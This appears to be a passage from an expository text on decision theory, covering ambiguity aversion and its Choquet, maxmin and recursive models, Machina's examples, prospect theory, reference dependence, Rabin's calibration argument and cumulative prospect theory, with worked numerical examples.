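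The die plays the same role as Raiffa's coin. Someone who chooses the unknown bag for both colours has an even chance of €10.20 whichever chip is drawn. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants seem to have treated their choices as one combined bet, while the rest judged each choice on its own. If the reply about order is right, rolling the die before the draw should restore the aversion, but the order made little difference. In a follow-up study, filling the unknown bag only after rolling the die did not restore it either.

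People in the control group could have hedged by mentally picking a colour at random. If they had, filling the bag after their choice would have made this hedge useless, and more of them would have taken the known bag, but Baillon and colleagues found no such change. People thus often accept a hedge built into an experiment but rarely seem to construct their own, so experiments that pay for one randomly selected choice probably underestimate ambiguity aversion.

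### Unlikely events and losses

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that experiments have confirmed that Ellsberg's pattern is typical. But his bets all involve moderately likely gains. When a gain is unlikely, many people prefer the unknown odds. With losses, people tend to prefer the unknown odds if the loss is about as likely as not, and the known odds if it is unlikely.

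Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and someone would rather bet on any one of the colours than take a known 10% chance of the same prize. Each colour then has a capacity above 0.1, so the ten capacities add up to more than 1. A convex capacity rules this out, because its values for mutually exclusive events add up to at most 1. No set of priors fits these preferences either, because every prior in it would have to give each colour a probability above 0.1. The Choquet model can represent them, but only by giving up ambiguity aversion as a general rule.

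Losses are a problem for the Choquet model even when the capacity is not convex. Suppose red and black each have a capacity of 0.4 in the unknown two-colour urn, and a bet has a utility of −1 on red and 0 on black. Its Choquet value is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, which is worse than the −0.5 from the known urn. The capacity that makes a person avoid unknown odds for gains therefore also makes them avoid unknown odds for losses. Cumulative prospect theory deals with this by using separate capacities for gains and losses.

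### Epstein's criticism

Ellsberg's choices in the three-colour urn look like the clearest case of ambiguity aversion, so a definition ought to match them. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, showed with two numerical capacities that convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for them:

| Event | Capacity that is not convex | Convex capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8/24 | 2/24 |
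| Black | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Yellow | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Black or yellow | 13/24 | 8/24 |
| Red or black | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Red or yellow | 12/24 | 12/24 |

Someone with the non-convex capacity prefers a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow, as Ellsberg's respondents did. This capacity is not convex because its values for black and yellow sum to 14/24, more than the 13/24 it assigns to "black or yellow". Someone with the convex capacity makes the opposite choices, preferring the unknown odds both times.

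The convex example works because this person treats red's known chance of 1/3 as if it were 1/12. Schmeidler's setting excludes this because a bet on red must be as good as a one-third chance of winning on the roulette wheel. If red has a capacity of 1/3 and black or yellow 2/3, convexity implies that black and yellow cannot both be better than red. Even then, Ellsberg's choices do not imply convexity. Epstein mainly criticizes economists who apply the definition to acts whose outcomes are plain prizes, where there is no wheel to make capacities match known chances.

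He takes another example from Zhang. An urn holds 100 red, black, green and white balls. Red and black together number 50, and so do black and green. A cautious person might give each event the probability of the largest part of it whose probability is known. "Red or black", "black or green" and "red, black or green" then each get 1/2, and black gets 0. The inequality for convexity fails, since 1/2 + 0 is less than 1/2 + 1/2. These capacities are also the lowest probabilities the events have across all possible urns, so a maxmin person who considers every possible urn values each bet on an event as the Choquet model does. The models differ on a half-and-half mixture of the bets on "red or black" and "black or green". The mixture wins with a chance of 1/2 in every possible urn, and maxmin values it at 1/2. The Choquet integral gives it 1/4, which is hard to defend for a gamble with known odds.

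Epstein defines ambiguity aversion the way economists define risk aversion, by comparison with a neutral person. The theorist first lists the events that count as unambiguous. One person is more ambiguity averse than another if the first prefers an unambiguous act to an ambiguous one whenever the second does. A neutral person assigns probabilities to all events and cares only about the resulting lotteries, but may weight those probabilities as in rank-dependent utility. Someone is ambiguity averse if they are more ambiguity averse than some neutral person.

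Suppose a neutral person thinks the three colours equally likely and gives a weight of 8/24 to a chance of 1/3 and 13/24 to a chance of 2/3. The person with the non-convex capacity values the known bets the same as this neutral person does and the ambiguous ones lower, and is therefore ambiguity averse. As Epstein admits, the definition has the drawback that the theorist decides in advance which events are unambiguous instead of finding this out from choices.

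### Belief and caution

A capacity records only a person's willingness to bet on an event, so someone who gives black a capacity of 1/6 may think there are few black balls or may be wary of betting on them. Sarin and Wakker (1992), in *A General Theory for Quantifying Beliefs*, suggest that this willingness depends on confidence in one's judgement as well as on how likely the event seems.

Sets of priors do not solve the problem of separating belief from caution. For example, one person might be sure that the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls and value each bet by its worst case. Another might think any number from 0 to 60 is possible, and give the worst case a weight of ¾ and the best case ¼. The second person values a bet on black at ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 2/3 = 1/6 and a bet on red or black at ¾ × 1/3 + ¼ × 1 = 1/2. The first person's values are the same. Both value every act on this urn as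 if 15 of the unknown balls were the colour with the better prize and 45 the colour with the worse one, so no choice between such acts can tell them apart. An experimenter who wants to separate belief from caution needs other evidence, such as choices made with different information about the urn.

### The link between Allais and Ellsberg

Dislike of unknown odds and the weighting of known ones could both come from a general pessimism. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva report an experiment in which people who made Allais's choices were significantly more likely to make Ellsberg's as well. Dean and Ortoleva propose a single axiom for both patterns. Under this axiom, if two options are equally good, any option that averages their *outcomes* is at least as good as either.

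Averaging outcomes is a hedge even when the odds are known, as with the tickets in Wakker's coin example. Dean and Ortoleva show that, with the usual supporting axioms, someone who satisfies the hedging axiom evaluates lotteries with known odds using whichever of a set of pessimistic weighting functions gives the lowest value. For events with unknown odds, the person uses whichever of a set of priors gives the lowest value.

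But the axiom does not guarantee Ellsberg's choices. Suppose someone's priors give red in the unknown urn a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, while their weighting function turns a known chance of 0.5 into 0.35. A bet on the unknown urn is then worth 0.4 and a bet on the known urn 0.35. This person likes every hedge and still prefers the unknown urn, because they distort known probabilities more than unknown ones. Dean and Ortoleva need a further axiom to exclude such preferences.

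### Machina's examples

The Choquet model keeps the sure-thing principle only for comonotonic acts. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, asked whether people satisfy even this remainder. In one of his examples, an urn holds 50 balls marked 1 or 2 and 51 balls marked 3 or 4, in unknown proportions within each group:

| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
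| K | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| L | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| M | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| N | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

K has known odds, and L has unknown odds with very slightly better prospects, so an ambiguity-averse person may well choose K. M and N are both ambiguous, so the same person might choose N because of the extra ball. The Choquet model does not allow this pair of choices. It ranks K above L exactly when "1 or 2" has a higher capacity than "1 or 3", and it ranks M above N under the same condition. Changing the shared payments on balls 1 and 4 does not affect their ranks, so it cannot affect the preference. This property is called tail-separability.

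The other example, the reflection example, uses 50 balls marked 1 or 2 and 50 marked 3 or 4:

| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| G | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| G′ | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| F′ | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

F′ is F read from right to left, and G′ is G read from right to left. The information about the urn is the same in both directions, so someone who prefers F to G should prefer F′ to G′. But in the Choquet model F is better than G exactly when ball 2 has a higher capacity than ball 3, and then G′ is better than F′. The model is consistent with the symmetry only if the person is indifferent in both choices. People have a reason to prefer one act to the other, because G pays a sure $4,000 on one half of the urn and puts all the ambiguity in the other half, while F spreads a smaller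 ambiguity over both halves.

L'Haridon and Placido (2010) offered people these bets in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, and over 70% violated tail-separability. Indifferent people who choose at random would violate it about half the time, so indifference alone does not easily explain the result.

Maxmin does slightly better. If its set of priors treats the two halves of the urn alike, it allows a preference for F over G, though never the reverse. Let $0, $4,000 and $8,000 have utilities of 0, c and 1, and let p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of balls 2 and 3. F has an expected utility of c/2 + (1 − c)p₂ + cp₃, and G has c/2 + p₃. Because p₂ and p₃ have the same minimum over the set, the minimum of their weighted average, (1 − c)p₂ + cp₃, is at least the minimum of p₃, so F is at least as good as G.

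### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 mostly respond to the other difficulties. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* gives axioms for a model that Tversky and Craig Fox first considered in 1995. It replaces the capacity v with g(ν), where g is a weighting function for known probabilities and ν(E) is the known chance that a person finds as good as a bet on E. When the odds are known, the model is rank-dependent utility, so it allows Allais's choices as well as Ellsberg's. It also resolves Epstein's two examples. In the non-convex example, black has a capacity of 7/24, below the 8/24 for a known chance of 1/3, so ν(black) is below 1/3. In the convex example, black has a capacity of 4/24, above red's 2/24, so ν(black) is above 1/3. But the model still values bets with a Choquet integral, so it keeps tail-separability.

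Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, first turn an act into a single lottery, using capacities as the chances of reaching each outcome level, and then apply whatever rule the person uses for lotteries. Most models of ambiguity instead evaluate the act under each possible probability and then combine the results, which takes 61 calculations for the three-colour urn, one for each possible number of black balls. Suppose one bet pays $6 on blue, which has a capacity of 0.25, and another pays $5 on yellow, which has a capacity of 0.28. Under their method, someone who goes by expected money prefers the bet on blue ($1.50 against $1.40), but someone whose utility is the square root of money prefers the bet on yellow (an expected utility of 0.63 against 0.61).

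The model allows almost any rule for ranking lotteries, but Machina's examples are still a problem for it. K's lottery stochastically dominates L's exactly when M's dominates N's, so every rule that respects dominance ranks K against L the same way as M against N. In the reflection example, a capacity that respects the symmetry gives F and G the same lottery.

*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* instead lets the capacity change with how good the act is. An act's value V is the number that equals its Choquet integral under the capacity for level V. An experimenter can measure the capacity at each level by finding acts that a person considers as good as a sure utility. If a sure utility of 0.2 is as good as an act that adds 0.25 to it on black and subtracts 0.05 otherwise, black's capacity at that level is 0.05/(0.25 + 0.05) = 1/6. If at 0.6 the same gain makes up for a loss of 0.10, the capacity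 there is about 0.29. In Baillon and Laetitia Placido's 2019 experiment, many participants became less ambiguity averse as they became better off overall, which supports this kind of change. The model can fit the example with 101 balls if the two pairs of acts lie at different levels. It cannot fit the reflection example, because F and G have the same value if balls 2 and 3 have equal capacities at every level.

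In 1987 Uzi Segal treated an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery in which the first stage determines the contents of the urn and the second determines the ball drawn. The person replaces each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and then evaluates the first stage by the same rule. Suppose utility is linear, the probability weighting function is w(p) = p², and the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 red balls out of 100. A bet that pays 1 on red is then worth 0.0625 if there are 25 red balls and 0.5625 if there are 75. An even chance of these values is worth 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the same bet on a known 50–50 urn. The same weighting function thus produces both caution about known odds and aversion to unknown ones.

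Dillenberger and Segal (2015) show in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples* that this theory can accommodate all of Machina's cases. In the reflection example, G's second-stage lottery depends only on how many balls are marked 3, while F's also depends on how many are marked 2. The two acts are therefore different two-stage lotteries, and a person can prefer either. The theory gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom that the number of stages does not matter.

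## Reference points and loss aversion in prospect theory

Rank-dependent utility and the models of ambiguity change only the weights of outcomes. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, also changes the outcomes. In their theory, people value gains and losses measured from a reference point instead of their final wealth.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow outcomes to be gains and losses, because they don't specify what an outcome is. The ice-cream vendor who has $200 can list good weather as "own $250" or as "gain $50". If the vendor always measures from the same point and satisfies the axioms for lotteries over gains and losses, the vendor ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some function of gains and losses, which is linear in probabilities. Someone who follows Yaari's dual theory can care only about final wealth and still have preferences that are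 not linear in probabilities. A person can therefore depart from Bernoulli by evaluating gains and losses or by treating probabilities nonlinearly, without doing both. Prospect theory combines the two departures, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### The same money from two starting points

Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more. Of these, 84% chose the sure 500. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Only 31% took the sure loss.

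Both groups faced the same choice of final amounts, 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Any theory in which only final amounts matter predicts the same answer to both questions, whether or not it weights probabilities, so the result counts against rank-dependent utility over wealth as much as against Bernoulli's theory. The money was imaginary, but a gap of 53 percentage points is far too large to be chance in groups of this size. One could reply that 1,500 after a loss is a different outcome from 1,500 after a gain. That saves the axioms, as the reply about regret did for Allais's choices, but it makes people's utilities depend on a reference point.

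Kahneman and Tversky also took choices between gains and turned every gain into an equal loss. The table shows how many people chose the smaller but likelier amount:

| Smaller, likelier amount | Larger, less likely amount | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 8% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 58% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% | 8% |
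| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 27% | 70% |

The majority preference reverses between gains and losses in every row, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. A general dislike of uncertainty therefore cannot explain the common ratio effect. If people took the sure gain of 3,000 because they wanted certainty, they should also have taken the sure loss, but 92% preferred to gamble.

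### Editing and evaluation

In the 1979 theory, a person first edits the options into a simpler form and then evaluates them. Editing starts with coding outcomes as gains or losses. The person may then add up the chances of identical outcomes, round off awkward numbers, and set aside a sure part, so that an 80% chance of 300 and a 20% chance of 200 becomes a sure 200 plus an 80% chance of another 100. The person also drops what the options have in common.

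This last operation explains another result. In a two-stage game, people had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would get a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000 if they reached the second stage. Overall, this gave them a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, as in the second row of the table. But 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000 in the two-stage game, compared with 35% in the table. Apparently they ignored the shared first stage. In the problems with 1,000 and 2,000 pounds, they would likewise have ignored the initial gift, because both options included it.

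Editing makes it hard to determine what the theory predicts. The same lottery can end up in different forms depending on the lotteries offered with it and the order of the editing operations, and Kahneman and Tversky gave no complete rule for that order.

For the evaluation they assumed at most two outcomes other than zero. A lottery that gives x with probability p and y with probability q is worth

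π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y),

where π is a weight for each separate probability, with the dominance problem that Quiggin later removed, and v is the value function, with v(0) = 0. If both outcomes are gains, or both are losses, and zero is impossible, the person counts the outcome nearer to zero as certain and weights only the difference.

Kahneman and Tversky gave the value function v three properties, and supported each with choices in which the decision weights cancel. Offered either a 25% chance of 6,000, or a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000, 82% of participants chose the second option. Dividing by π(0.25) gives v(6,000) < v(4,000) + v(2,000), so v is concave for gains, flattening as they grow. When the same amounts were losses, 70% preferred the single 25% chance of losing 6,000, so v also flattens as losses grow, which makes it convex for losses.

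The third property is loss aversion, which means that a loss matters more than an equal gain. Most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same amount x, so v(x) is smaller than −v(−x). They dislike it more as x grows, so v must also be steeper for losses than for gains.

The curvature of the value function is enough to explain the majority choices from the two starting points. Suppose v(x) = √x for gains and −2√|x| for losses, and an even chance has a weight of ½. The sure gain of 500 is then worth 22.4 and the even chance of gaining 1,000 is worth 15.8, so the sure gain is preferred. The sure loss of 500 is worth −44.7 and the even chance of losing 1,000 is worth −31.6, so the gamble is preferred. The factor of 2, which represents loss aversion, doesn't change either choice because it scales both losses equally. It matters in bets that mix gains with losses.

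### Markowitz's earlier theory

The economist Harry Markowitz proposed a value function for gains and losses in 1952. In *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, Scholten and Read describe the informal survey he relied on. People preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. They would rather lose 10 cents for sure than take a one-in-ten chance of losing $1, but would rather take a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for sure.

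Markowitz kept the value linear in probabilities, so all attitudes to risk had to come from the shape of the utility curve. The curve is convex and then concave for gains, and concave and then convex for losses, as one moves away from the reference point.

People prefer a one-in-ten chance of 10x to a certain x when x is small, but not when x is large. Prospect theory explains the preference at small sums by the extra weight people give to the one-in-ten chance. It can explain why the preference disappears at large sums only if v(x)/v(10x) rises with x, where v is the value function. If v is the square root, this ratio is 0.32 for every x, so a person would either take all such gambles or refuse them all.

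Even chances distinguish Markowitz's theory from prospect theory better. Markowitz's curve still implies that people will gamble for small gains, whereas in prospect theory the value function and the low weight of an even chance both favour the sure gain, whatever its size. Scholten and Read report that when Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tested this in 1990, majorities gambled for small gains and played safe with large ones, at chances of both 0.5 and 0.8, which favours Markowitz's theory. For losses, the results fitted neither theory consistently. In Scholten and Read's own experiments, most people followed Markowitz's pattern for gains, but for losses participants split into five groups, including people who always gambled, people who never did and people with no definite pattern. The reflection effect therefore describes majorities in particular problems better than it describes a typical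 person.

### Rabin's calibration argument

Many people would turn down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. Expected utility of wealth can explain this only with a concave utility curve. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that a curve concave enough to explain it has absurd consequences.

Suppose someone would refuse this bet at any level of wealth. Refusing it at wealth W means that the $11 above W add no more utility than the $10 below W. Since the utility curve is concave, the $10 just below W add at most 10/11 as much utility as the $11 just below W. So if we divide wealth into steps of $11, each step adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the one below it.

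If the $11 step just above the person's present wealth is worth 1 unit of utility, the following steps are worth at most 0.91, 0.83, 0.75 and so on. All the steps above present wealth, including the first, are together worth at most 1/(1 − 10/11) = 11. The steps below present wealth are worth at least 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on, so the first nine, which make $99, are together worth at least 14.9. Losing $100 therefore takes away more utility than any gain can add, and the person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum, however large.

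The argument holds even if the person would refuse the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. If they would refuse it at every level from $100 below their present wealth to $1,100 above it, they must still refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $500,000. By the end of that range an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start, and because the utility curve is concave, its value cannot rise again as wealth increases.

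Loss aversion avoids this because the reference point moves with the person's wealth. If v is linear on each side and losses count double, the small bet is worth ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.5 at every level of wealth. The same person accepts an even chance of losing $100 or gaining more than $200.

### Replies to Rabin

Some economists replied that Rabin had not refuted expected utility. Ariel Rubinstein wanted the term to cover utilities that depend on gains and losses, and James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed to models in which utility depends on income instead of wealth. They are right about the axioms, for the reason given at the start. But utility of income is reference dependence, as Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues argue in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (2017), and it gives up Bernoulli's assumption that only final wealth matters.

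A second reply is to keep defining utility over final wealth but to weight the probabilities. A person with rank-dependent utility that is linear in wealth refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever w(0.5), the weight on the gain, is below 10/21, or about 0.476. Experimenters usually find lower values. With w(0.5) = 0.42, the person refuses this bet at every wealth level but accepts an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $139.

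This works for the even bet, but William Neilson noted in 2001 that one can rebuild the paradox using the probability r for which w(r) = ½. A bet that wins $11 with probability r and loses $10 otherwise gives the gain and the loss equal weights. If the person also refuses this bet, Rabin's steps go through as before. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to non-expected utility theories in general.

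Bleichrodt and colleagues offered the rebuilt bet, in euros, to 77 students in Rotterdam. At even odds, 88% refused it. The researchers had already measured r for each student (0.63 on average), and also offered each student the bet with their own r as the chance of winning. Even then, 74% refused, which is hard to explain by weighting alone. Correcting instead for separate weights for gains and losses barely changed the odds, and 87% refused.

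They also changed the reference point directly. In one question, the students would get an extra €11 and chose between €0 and the bet, which could win them €11 or lose them €10. In another, they would get an extra €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a roughly even chance of €21 or nothing. Both questions offered a choice between €11 in total and a gamble on €22 or €1. When the gamble involved a loss, 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% when it did not.

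Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence causes Rabin's paradox and that probability weighting plays no part. The role of reference dependence is well supported, though the 16-point gap comes from a small sample (p = 0.04). The claim about probability weighting holds for the bet with losses, where the weights for the gain and the loss nearly cancel. But most students also played safe when the question contained no losses, and the researchers themselves attribute that caution to pessimistic weighting of gains. Fully explaining caution about small sums therefore requires both reference dependence and probability weighting.

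Another doubt is whether people would still refuse a bet if they were $100,000 richer, since experimenters cannot give students that much to find out. Cox, Sadiraj and two co-authors came close in 2013 by arranging with a casino to offer large sums with a small chance of real payment. Most of their 41 German students preferred a sure amount to an even chance of €110 more or €100 less, for sure amounts from €3,000 to €110,000. This contradicts expected utility of wealth. It does not show why people choose this way, though students may take the sure amount as the reference point and see the €100 as a loss.

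### Where the reference point comes from

So the predictions depend on the reference point, which the 1979 theory does not determine. A theorist who chooses it after seeing the data can make the theory fit nearly any result. Kahneman and Tversky usually took the reference point to be what a person owns now, but they allowed expectations and the wording of a problem to shift it. An unexpected tax deduction from a salary, for example, feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain. According to a talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, Markowitz had measured gains and losses from "customary wealth". This differs from present wealth after a recent windfall.

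Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, take the reference point to be what the person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even though the money is an addition to present wealth. In their model, the utility of an outcome c given an expected outcome r is

m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

Here m is ordinary utility from consumption and μ adds a feeling of gain or loss, with losses counting more. Someone who expected a gamble compares the outcome with each amount the gamble could have given and averages the resulting feelings, weighted by probability. If they expected an even chance of $0 or $100, getting $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100.

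Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the model with a shopper. Let a pair of shoes be worth $100 to her, and let each dollar of gain add a further 1 to her utility and each dollar of loss subtract a further 3. A lost dollar then lowers her utility by 4 in total, and a gained dollar raises it by 2. If she expects to go home without shoes, paying a price p lowers her utility by 4p and getting the shoes raises it by 200, so she buys only up to $50. If she expects to buy at price p, buying gives her a utility of 100 − p. Backing out gives her p − 300, because she gains p dollars and loses the shoes relative to what she expected. She therefore buys up to $200.

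At any price between $50 and $200, she will carry out either plan if she expects to. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a self-fulfilling plan a personal equilibrium, and assume that people can pick the best one. For her that means buying when the price is below $100, as she would without loss aversion. In this version, loss aversion affects choices only when something is uncertain. Suppose she expects an even chance that the shoes will be free and an even chance that they will cost too much to buy. If the shop then surprises her with a price in between, she will pay up to $75 instead of $50, because she had partly expected to own the shoes.

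The model also applies to taxi drivers, who in some studies tend to stop earlier after a good morning, as if they had an income target for the day. If the target is what they expected to earn, they may stop early after an unexpectedly good morning, but they go out and keep working on a day they know will be good.

Most experiments cannot show whether the reference point is the status quo or what people expect, since people who receive a mug in a laboratory probably expect to keep it. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a field study by John List, in which inexperienced collectors of sports cards were reluctant to trade what they had just received, while experienced traders, who presumably expect to part with cards, showed little reluctance. The result fits their theory but may also reflect other effects of experience. Applying the theory still requires judgement about which expectations are recent enough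 to count. A shopper who first thinks of shoes when she sees the price has different expectations from one who has wondered about the price for weeks.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that utility is linear in probabilities for a given reference point, a simplification they acknowledge goes against the evidence. But the value of a gamble is no longer linear once the person has come to expect that same gamble. Suppose a gain adds its own size to utility, a loss subtracts three times its size, and the person expects a 25% chance of $100. Consumption is worth 25 on average. With probability 0.25 × 0.75, the person wins and compares this with getting nothing, which adds 0.1875 × 100. With the same probability, they get nothing and compare this with winning, which subtracts 0.1875 × 300. The total is 25 + 18.75 − 56.25 = −12.5. If value were linear, it would be 25, a quarter of the value of a sure $100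 that the person expects. Someone who expected nothing would accept the gamble as a free ticket, and once they had come to expect it, they would not give it up. By their own utility function, they end up worse off than if they had never been offered the ticket, since expecting nothing and getting nothing is worth 0.

### An axiomatic theory from July 2026

Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, proposes a third source of the reference point. It is the outcome that maximises the value of the gain side minus a penalty for the loss side. The theory keeps probabilities as they are, and values a lottery that gives z above the reference point with probability p, and y below it otherwise, at

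pv₉(z) − (1 − p)vₗ(y)/λ, with λ = vₗ′(y)/v₉′(z).

Here v₉ and vₗ are the utilities for gains and losses, and a dash marks the slope. The index λ thus follows from the two slopes and the size of the outcomes, so it does not have to be estimated separately. Because λ divides the loss in this theory, a larger λ means a smaller penalty, whereas in most theories it means more loss aversion.

Three of the six axioms are completeness, transitivity and continuity. A fourth requires independence only for mixtures that share a reference point and move no outcome across it. Preferences can therefore reverse when mixing changes the reference point, even if probabilities are not weighted. Allais's choices of A and D follow only if the utilities satisfy two further inequalities. If every outcome is a gain, the theory reduces to expected utility. The theory blocks Rabin's argument because the penalty shrinks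 as the range of outcomes grows.

Charles-Cadogan's axioms are less informative than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which mention only choices; the proof derives the utilities from them. Three of Charles-Cadogan's axioms, including the one on independence, already contain λ, and one of the three also contains the utilities and the penalty formula. An experimenter therefore could not check these three axioms by observing choices alone.

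The penalty also shrinks too much, which makes the person accept terrible bets, the opposite of the problem with Rabin's person, who refuses excellent ones. As the prize approaches the top of the range, the slope of v₉ falls to zero and the loss drops out of the formula. With the reference point held fixed, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize close enough to the top then outweighs a nearly certain loss of any size.

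Charles-Cadogan also argues that ordinary separate utilities for gains and losses cannot make the break-even chance of winning fall as the prize grows. But the proof uses a positive utility for the loss. If the loss has negative utility, the break-even chance does fall, so the older, simpler model does just as well on this point.

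## Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory gave each probability its own weight, so it had the dominance problem that Quiggin solved by weighting outcomes by rank. Several people then combined Quiggin's solution with the separate treatment of gains and losses. According to Chateauneuf and Wakker's *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (1999), Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden put such a formula, without axioms, in the appendix of a 1989 paper. Tversky and Kahneman published their version in 1992 and called it cumulative prospect theory. It keeps the 1979 value function v, which flattens in both directions from the reference point and is steeper for losses, but it weights outcomes by rank, separately for gains and for losses. It covers lotteries with any number of outcomes and acts with unknown probabilities.

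### Counting from both ends

Suppose an act gives gains x₁, …, xₖ, from the largest to the smallest, on the events A₁, …, Aₖ. It gives losses y₁, …, yₘ, from the worst to the mildest, on the events B₁, …, Bₘ, and nothing otherwise. The person has two capacities, W⁺ for gains and W⁻ for losses. The decision weights are

πᵢ⁺ = W⁺(A₁ or … or Aᵢ) − W⁺(A₁ or … or Aᵢ₋₁) for gains,

πⱼ⁻ = W⁻(B₁ or … or Bⱼ) − W⁻(B₁ or … or Bⱼ₋₁) for losses,

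and the value of the act is

π₁⁺v(x₁) + … + πₖ⁺v(xₖ) + π₁⁻v(y₁) + … + πₘ⁻v(yₘ).

The weight of a gain is the capacity of the event that the outcome is at least as good, minus the capacity of the event that it is better. The weight of a loss is the capacity of the event that the outcome is at least as bad, minus the capacity of the event that it is worse. If the probabilities are known, two weighting functions, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses, replace the capacities. The weight of a gain is then w⁺(probability of at least that gain) − w⁺(probability of a larger gain), and the weight of a loss is w⁻(probability of at least that loss) − w⁻(probability of a larger loss).

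Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a die. If you roll an even number you receive that many dollars, and if you roll an odd number you pay that many. Winning $6 is the best outcome and has a probability of 1/6, so its weight is w⁺(1/6). Winning $4 has the weight w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and winning $2 has w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). Losses are weighted in the same way with w⁻, starting from the worst, a loss of $5. The value of the game is the sum of the six outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight.

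The curves that they estimated from their 1992 experiment give these numbers:

| Outcome | Decision weight | Value v | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −$1 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −$3 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$5 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4, so this person refuses the game although it pays 50 cents on average. All six outcomes have the same probability, but winning $6 and losing $5 have about twice the weight of any other outcome, because they are the largest gain and the largest loss.

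In the table, the weights of the three gains add up to w⁺(½) = 0.42 and those of the three losses to w⁻(½) = 0.45, for a total of 0.87. Because gains and losses have separate weighting functions, the total for a mixed gamble can be below or above one. In a gamble with only gains or only losses, the weights sum to one if we include the weight of getting nothing.

Cumulative prospect theory avoids the violations of stochastic dominance that separate weighting caused. The argument that rank-dependent utility respects dominance still works when we build up the value from zero in both directions, since a dominating lottery has at least as high a chance of reaching any given gain and no higher a chance of falling to any given loss. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the new theory, unlike the 1979 version, cannot explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard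 to see.

### One Choquet integral or two

Let f⁺ be the act f with every loss replaced by zero, and f⁻ the same act with every gain replaced by zero. The value of f is then

V(f) = ∫v(f⁺) dW⁺ − ∫[−v(f⁻)] dW⁻,

where both integrals are Choquet integrals. The second one averages the sizes of the losses, which is why it has a minus sign.

Schmeidler's model has a single capacity, and the weight of a loss is the capacity that its event adds to the events with better outcomes. Call that event B, and let C be the event of an even worse loss. In his model, B's weight is W⁺(not C) − W⁺(neither B nor C). Now suppose that, for every event E,

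W⁻(E) = 1 − W⁺(not E).

B's weight is then W⁻(B or C) − W⁻(C), as in cumulative prospect theory. In this special case the two integrals merge into one, the weights sum to one, and the theory becomes Choquet expected utility with utility function v. With known probabilities the condition becomes w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p), and the theory reduces to rank-dependent utility.

The condition requires w⁺(½) and w⁻(½) to sum to one, so they cannot both be below a half. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated both to be below a half for all 25 of their participants. Setting w⁻ equal to w⁺, as in the 1979 theory, fitted the data better than the condition did.

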